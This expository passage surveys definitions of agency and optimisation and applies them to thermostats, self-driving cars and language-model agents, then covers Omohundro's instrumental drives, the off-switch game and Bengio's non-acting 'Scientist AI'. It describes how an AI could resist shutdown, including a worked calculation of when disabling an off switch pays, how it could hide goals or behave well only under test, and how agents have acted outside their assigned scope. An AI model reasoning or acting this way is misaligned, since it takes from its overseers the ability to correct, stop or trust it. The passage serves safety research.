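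Selection is easier to evaluate than control, because an observer can compare the chosen option with a random one from the same set. To evaluate control, the observer has to decide what would have happened without the controller, which no record shows.

Strong controllers often contain a selection process. A chess program plays a single game in which every move counts, but it examines many possible moves before making one. An MPC controller likewise examines many possible braking commands before applying one. Demski notes that such a system can be judged by how well its plans score in its model or by what happens in the world. The car on the wet road did well by the first standard, because its solver solved every problem correctly, but failed by the second, because it crossed the stop line.

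Demski could not find an exact boundary between selection and control. Perfect feedback does not separate them, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Control also does not require that earlier choices change later options. A gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds never changes those odds, but Demski still calls this control because every loss counts. He concluded that the two terms might describe ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system.

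Wentworth proposed asking where the search takes place. Suppose somebody has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. They can compare the rocks one by one on a balance, or weigh them all, record the weights in a spreadsheet and compare them there. The spreadsheet can also answer later questions, such as which rocks add up to a certain weight. The balance introduces fewer errors, because nobody has to rely on recorded figures or match them to the right rocks. As in his theorem on regulators, the value of a model depends on how varied the tasks are, and a thermostat has only one task.

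### Flint's and Kenton's tests

Two later definitions do not depend on whether a system searches. In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), Alex Flint calls something an optimising system if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even when something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets this definition. Flint applies the definition to the whole arrangement, including the surroundings that change, so he does not have to say which part does the optimising.

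In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. A thermostat alone doesn't meet this definition. If somebody replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat a trained policy the same way, because its weights stay fixed after training but would have been different if its actions had had different effects during training.

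### Five systems under four tests

All five systems in the table are agents under a literal reading of Russell and Norvig's definition. Kenton and colleagues gave their own verdicts on thermostats and trained policies, and Demski classed thermostats as controllers. Most of the other verdicts come from applying the definitions to systems described in earlier sections.

| System | Hubinger: does it search inside? | Demski: selection or control? | Flint: does it return to a target? | Kenton: would it adapt? |
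|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Control | Yes | No |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | No | Control | Yes | No |
| MPC-driven car | Yes | Control with selection inside | Yes, within limits | Only if it updates its model |
| Learned driving policy | Unknown | Control | Yes, where it can recover | No, once training ends |
| Printing route planner | Yes | Selection | No | No |

The thermostat and the regulator pass Flint's test because they correct disturbances. If a gust moves the regulated system 5 units from its target, the regulator reduces the distance to 1.9 after one step and 0.7 after two. Both devices fail Hubinger's test because neither compares alternatives while it runs. They fail Kenton's test because their rules would stay the same if their actions had different effects. If somebody wires the regulator's motor backwards, for example, the same rule increases the distance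 from 5 to 8.1 and then 13.1.

The MPC-driven car passes Hubinger's test because its solver compares plans using an explicit cost function. It passes Flint's as long as some plan meets its limits, so it recovers from a small skid but not from a speed at which it can no longer stop. Whether it passes Kenton's depends on whether it corrects its model, as the cart that had to travel from 0 to 10 shows. If the cart's motor is reversed and its model stays the same, it moves to −10, then −30, and keeps going in the wrong direction. If it corrects its model, it still moves to −10 first, but then it estimates that b is −1, sends a command of −20 and arrives at 10.

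Kenton's test therefore detects whether a system learns about the effects of its actions, while Hubinger's detects whether it searches, and a system can do either without the other. Åström's self-tuning regulator updates its model as it runs but calculates each command from a formula, so it passes Kenton's test and fails Hubinger's. An MPC controller with a fixed model passes Hubinger's test because it searches for each command, but it fails Kenton's because it doesn't learn.

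Hubinger's and Flint's tests differ most on the route planner. It searches thoroughly, but it does nothing to bring the car back if the driver takes a wrong turn. In the discussion under Demski's essay, one commenter argued that anything that searches internally must also pass Flint's test, since the program's memory moves reliably towards the best answer. Another replied that a search with a wrong map may optimise nothing in the surroundings. The first commenter was treating a good route in memory as the target, while the second meant the car reaching its destination. If the driver prints a new route after every wrong turn, the driver and planner together pass Flint's test for the journey.

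The planner fails Kenton's test because it would print the same sheet even if drivers did the opposite of every instruction. A planner that recorded whether drivers obeyed, and changed its wording until more of them did, would pass. Karnofsky said that a tool has no incentive to mislead, but this second planner would have one. Both planners are still tools by his test, which depends only on whether a system carries out its plans.

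The learned policy passes Flint's test in situations from which it can recover. Pomerleau widened the range of those situations for his van by including shifted images in the training. The policy fails Kenton's test because its weights no longer change, although a policy with a memory of recent events might adapt a little. The result of Hubinger's test is unclear, because nobody wrote a search into the network but training could in principle have produced one.

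### A goal with no solver to inspect

An engineer can read an MPC-driven car's cost function to see what the car is optimizing. If the car passes too close to a parked van, the engineer can look up the penalty for poor clearance and raise it, although the cost function does not reveal errors in the perception network that locates the van. With a learned policy, the reward is in the training program. The finished network contains only the weights that training produced, with no labels to show which ones affect clearance.

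Suppose a company trains a policy on recordings from heavy traffic, where there is nearly always a car ahead, which nearly always stops at red lights. The policy might learn to stop at red lights, or it might learn to stay 10 metres behind the car ahead. Both rules fit the recordings. If the policy learned the second, it restores its distance whenever the other car brakes or speeds up, so by Flint's test it pursues that goal persistently, even if no part of the network compares plans or represents the number 10. It also runs a red light if the car ahead does. The company can find this fault only with a test in which the two rules lead to different actions, such as a simulation in which the car ahead runs a red light.

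Demski warned that a system of this kind could pursue a harmful goal very effectively without any internal search. He thought, though with little confidence, that it would not deliberately behave well until it had a chance to misbehave, because waiting like this requires explicit planning. A network that had developed its own search might do so. If its plans took account of the tests, it could stop at every simulated red light while pursuing a goal that the simulation did not reveal.

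## General-purpose goal-seeking systems compared with narrow agents, 2008 to 2026

A self-driving car is a narrow agent because its objective, model and actions all concern one kind of task. A general-purpose goal-seeking system can take up many kinds of goal and pursue them in many ways. If the car's driving network had a hidden goal, it could act on it only by steering, accelerating and braking. A system that can also write programs, send messages and spend money has many more ways to pursue a goal, whether or not its designers chose that goal.

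### Five features that vary between systems

The table compares three systems on five features. The generalist robot policy is a model, such as π0.7, that follows spoken or written instructions. The language-model agent is a program in which a network trained on text chooses commands for software tools, such as a web browser or a command line.

| Feature | Robotaxi | Generalist robot policy | Language-model agent with tools |
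|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal, and how freely | The passenger picks a destination; the company fixes the rest | The user gives an instruction about objects nearby | The user gives almost any task that fits into words |
| What the model covers | Roads, traffic and the car | Objects in view and how they respond to the arm | Whatever people write about, including software, organisations and AI systems |
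| Which actions it has | Steering, throttle and brakes | Movements of joints and grippers | Any command its tools accept |
| Horizon | Seconds for a path, one trip for a route | A short burst of movement, within tasks that last minutes | Up to many hours of work |
| New means | Only through the company's updates | New combinations of familiar movements | Programs it writes, software it installs and, if permitted, other agents it starts |

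*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on four related scales. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so a moderate effect scores 2 in a simulation and 4 in the physical world. Goal complexity rises with the number of sub-goals a system must balance. Generality runs from 1 for a single task to 5 for every cognitive task people can do.

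| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, although it is less general. A narrow agent can therefore do serious harm, as the Tempe crash showed. The car and Claude score the same on goal complexity, but Waymo's engineers chose the car's sub-goals in advance, whereas Claude has to break each new request into steps.

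These scores are judgements about models from 2024 or earlier. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that the same model can have quite different profiles depending on its tools.

### How a language-model agent closes the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a shop's website displays the wrong prices, and to fix it. The work goes round a loop:

1. The agent's software puts the request into the context, which is the text the model receives as input.
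2. The model produces a command, such as one that opens the price file.
3. A tool carries out the command and returns the result as text.
4. The software adds the command and the result to the context.
5. The model chooses its next command from the longer context, and continues until it reports that the work is finished.

The tool's output serves as a sensor reading, and the command serves as a signal to an actuator. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a 1999 definition of agents that already allowed for "software sensors". The context serves as the state. If hₜ is the context, uₜ the command and yₜ₊₁ the result, then uₜ = π(hₜ), and the next context is hₜ followed by uₜ and yₜ₊₁.

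An agent's context estimates the state less well than a Kalman filter does, because it records what the tools returned at the time. If a colleague edits the price file after the agent has read it, the old prices stay in the context until the agent opens the file again. A Kalman filter increases the variance of its estimate between readings, but nothing in the context automatically marks old information as doubtful.

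The context can also improve the model's predictions. If a command fails because this version of a tool lacks some option, the error message remains in the context and the model can avoid that option. This resembles dual control, in which the designer adds the estimate b̂ to the state. It is not model updating in the strict sense, because the model's weights stay the same. The agent loses the information when the context ends, unless it has saved a note in a file.

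Most of these agents have no separate solver, but a language model can do some of what Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call explicit planning in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It can write out several approaches and compare them before it acts. As with a learned driving policy, an engineer will find no cost function to read. The objective may appear only in the user's request and, indirectly, in the weights.

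METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures these agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

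An agent might finish a long task by choosing one sensible command after another, so a 16-hour task horizon does not mean that the model compares plans extending 16 hours ahead.

### Omohundro's argument about shutdown and resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour. He considers a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more chess, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher than one that lets it stop. The robot can choose that plan without a survival instinct, because continuing to run is a means to more chess.

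The same reasoning applies to resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) lists computing power for the robot's algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. Copies of the robot in different places would also help, since losing one would matter less. Omohundro extends the argument to the goal itself. If an engineer is about to change the robot's goal from chess to draughts, the robot's model predicts less chess afterwards, so a plan that prevents the change scores higher.

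He called these tendencies drives and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". Other writers call them instrumental goals, because they help a system reach almost any other goal.

The argument requires a solver that plans far enough ahead, as a small example shows. Suppose a program earns one point for each hour it works, and there is a 1 per cent chance at the start of every hour that somebody will shut it down for good. It could spend its first two hours disabling the off switch, earning nothing and still facing the risk of shutdown during that time. If its solver counts points over the next 100 hours, leaving the switch alone earns an average of 62.8 points and disabling it earns 96. Over 5 hours, the averages are 4.9 points for leaving the switch alone and 2.9 for disabling it. Disabling the switch becomes the better choice once the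 horizon reaches 23 hours.

The solver chooses to disable the switch only under three conditions:

- **The model must represent shutdown.** A model that leaves it out predicts 100 points for 100 hours of ordinary work, so disabling the switch looks like a waste of two hours.
- **Some available action must affect shutdown.** If no command can reach the switch, the solver has nothing to choose between.
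- **The horizon must be long enough.** The extra hours of work have to outweigh the cost of securing them.

A robotaxi's trajectory planner meets none of these conditions. Its model predicts positions and speeds and has no variable for whether the company has switched the software off. It sets steering and speed, which do not determine whether the company takes the car out of service. It plans only seconds ahead, so a shutdown in ten minutes would fall outside every plan it compares.

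A language-model agent may meet all three conditions. Its training text describes how people stop programs, a command line may let it copy files or start another process, and its tasks can last for hours. This makes the plan possible, but whether the agent carries it out depends on the goal it acquired in training and the permissions its operators gave it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents had acted outside their assigned scope and broken into other organisations' systems. These cases show that such agents can find means nobody assigned to them, though not that they resist shutdown.

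### Objections to the argument

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that a solver's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. A chess program searches legal moves, and no sequence of legal moves buys a faster computer. The objection is correct for ordinary chess programs and trajectory planners, and it explains why they have never behaved like Omohundro's robot. It is much less reassuring for an agent whose search space includes any command a computer will accept.

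Resistance can also do the program more harm than good. In the example above, suppose that people would shut the program down at once if they noticed it tampering with its switch. Over 100 hours, tampering is no longer worthwhile if the chance of detection exceeds about 35 per cent. Good monitoring can therefore remove the incentive to tamper without changing the program's goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system weaker than its overseers would have reason to hide its goals until it could act on them safely. To do that, the system would need a model of its overseers and an even longer planning horizon.

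The content of some goals limits the drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. A task with a natural end also weakens the drives. If a program's work takes only five hours and it earns nothing afterwards, it gains nothing from running longer. But a badly worded task may have no natural end. An agent told to "keep the prices on the website correct", for instance, has reasons to continue indefinitely, unlike one told to "correct today's prices".

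The argument also assumes that the system compares plans by their long-term results. A policy that copies human demonstrations does not do this, but it might still resist shutdown if the people it learned from resisted similar things. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues treat imitating people as a separate route to self-preservation. They accept that nobody can say how likely a loss of human control is, and base their case for caution on how severe it would be.

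### The off-switch game

A designer could counteract these drives by making the system uncertain about its own objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a person without being sure what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

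Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner. Otherwise the owner needs them, and throwing them out loses 20.

| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (0.7) | Owner needs them (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
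| Propose it and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because the owner stops the robot only when the action would be bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working. In general, the incentive is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive if the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

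The result depends on the owner's decision carrying information about the papers rather than being random. If the owner allowed 70 per cent of proposals at random, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the robot would do better to act at once.

Confidence also weakens the robot's incentive to wait for its owner's decision. If the owner decides wrongly 10 per cent of the time, the robot in the table still does better by waiting, which is now worth 5.7. But if it is 95 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting 8.45, so it bypasses the owner. If it were completely certain, even the smallest chance of human error would make it bypass the owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is sometimes right. For example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

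A robot with no idea what its owner values would make useless proposals, so designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The model also covers only one decision and treats the person as the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the owner's wishes another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, investigate and then decide. The original model's bell-curve beliefs and particular formula for human mistakes are seldom realistic, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any pattern of belief and human error.

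### What a general agent must have learned

Whether an agent can plan around shutdown depends on its model, but many policies have no separate model for an engineer to inspect. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. This theorem concerns actual predictions, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator needed only a definite response to each state.

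A goal here is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a storeroom and then picking up a part, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a certain next state. An observer who sees only how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ with

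|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a lever releases a part on 70 per cent of pulls, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer tells the agent it can succeed either by pressing a green button and then getting at most k parts from ten pulls, or by pressing a red button and then getting more than k. With k = 6, the green option has a 35 per cent chance of success, so a competent agent presses red. With k = 7, the chance is 62 per cent, so it presses green. The observer can infer from this switch that the lever works about 70 per cent of the time, having seen only the agent's first button presses.

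For this probability and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 when n = 10 and 0.07 when n = 100. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results does not need an accurate model. For example, an agent choosing between two levers for a single pull only needs to have learned which is better, and it makes the same choice whether they work 90 and 20 per cent of the time or 60 and 50.

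The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed probabilities, and an agent whose choices are not random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the requirements for full observation and non-random choices, though a randomising agent gives a less accurate estimate and must have a failure rate below one half. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) derives guarantees for individual transitions, because real agents are good at some tasks and poor at others.

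Richens and colleagues tested agents with uneven competence in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The researchers could still recover fairly accurate probabilities from agents that did well on average.

However, the theorem does not show that a general agent has an accurate model of its own shutdown. If shutdown has a probability of 0.001 per step, the error bound for n = 100 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state, which rules out a permanent shutdown. Finally, it shows that an observer can extract the agent's knowledge from its choices, but not that the agent uses that knowledge to plan.

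### LeCun's design for a general agent

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed building the model and the solver explicitly. His design has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts future states.
- The cost module scores each predicted state. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, and another, the critic, learns from experience.
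- Short-term memory stores current and predicted states with their costs.
- The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

Apart from the configurator, this is model predictive control with learned parts. The critic estimates future costs, so it serves much the same purpose as the terminal cost V_f. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the design assumes that every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost. The actor can then improve a plan step by step instead of sampling thousands of plans at random.

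VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* describes the configurator as the module that lets a single architecture handle many tasks. To make tea, it might set perception to look for a kettle and add a penalty for every minute without tea. For a different task, it would change these settings and keep the same world model, so knowledge about how liquids pour would carry over.

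*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) notes that LeCun's plan for predicting at several time scales did not specify a concrete training objective or learning algorithm. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA later supplied some parts of LeCun's design, namely an encoder for perception, a learned world model and a solver, but people still do the configurator's work when they divide a task into stages or photograph the desired result.

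Designers can use a hard-wired cost to counteract Omohundro's drives, for example by including a large penalty for interfering with an off switch. Hard-wiring the cost also follows Russell and Norvig's advice to keep the performance standard where the learner cannot change it. But the penalty works only if the perception module detects the interference, and the solver will search for plans that achieve the same result without triggering the penalty. An agent of this design with a broad world model and a long planning horizon would meet the conditions of Omohundro's argument.

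### Bengio's design for a system that does not act

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would model the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use these theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system would have no goals in the world, and its training would reward accurate explanation regardless of what people did with the answers.

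People could use the Scientist AI for research or as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent ran a command, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the command would cause a specified harm. If the estimate were 3 per cent and the operators accepted at most 1 per cent, the guardrail would block the command.

Predictions can change the world, as when a forecast affects an election. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence, so that it gains nothing by steering events through its predictions. This resembles Drexler's rule that an adviser should score its advice regardless of whether the client accepts it.

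They also argue that more computing power would make such a system safer, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the network closer to it. This argument concerns the limit of unlimited computation, and a network with finite resources may still be some way from that solution. Their paper sets out a research plan, not a finished system.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the system is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask the Scientist AI what to do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. This closes the loop, just as connecting the printing planner to a car did. They therefore want security measures and laws to prevent such use. For people who build agents anyway, they suggest restricting an agent's knowledge to one domain, narrowing the scope of its actions or shortening its plans. Each of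 these limits would make the agent more like a robotaxi.

### Does generality grow by degrees?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree, and recent systems partly support this view. π0.7 uses one set of weights for tasks that previously required several specialist models. The time horizons measured by METR rose from minutes to many hours in three years, while the basic loop of context, command and result stayed the same.

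A robotaxi remains a narrow agent even if its driving improves. More training on traffic can improve its forecasts and its paths, but its output is still a path. To make it book a hotel, engineers would have to give it a way to receive that goal, knowledge about hotels and access to a booking system. That would be a different design, although they could build it from existing parts.

A narrow agent can already contain one of those parts. The Gemini-based network in Waymo's cars draws on knowledge of far more than roads, but a car can use it only to choose where to drive in the next few seconds. The same model could take many more kinds of action over a much longer time if it were connected to a command line, without any change to its weights.

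Gradual growth can also change behaviour abruptly. In the example of the program with an off switch, a solver with a 22-hour horizon leaves the switch alone, but one with a 23-hour horizon disables it. The two solvers have the same goal, model and actions, so testing the first would not reveal what the second would do.
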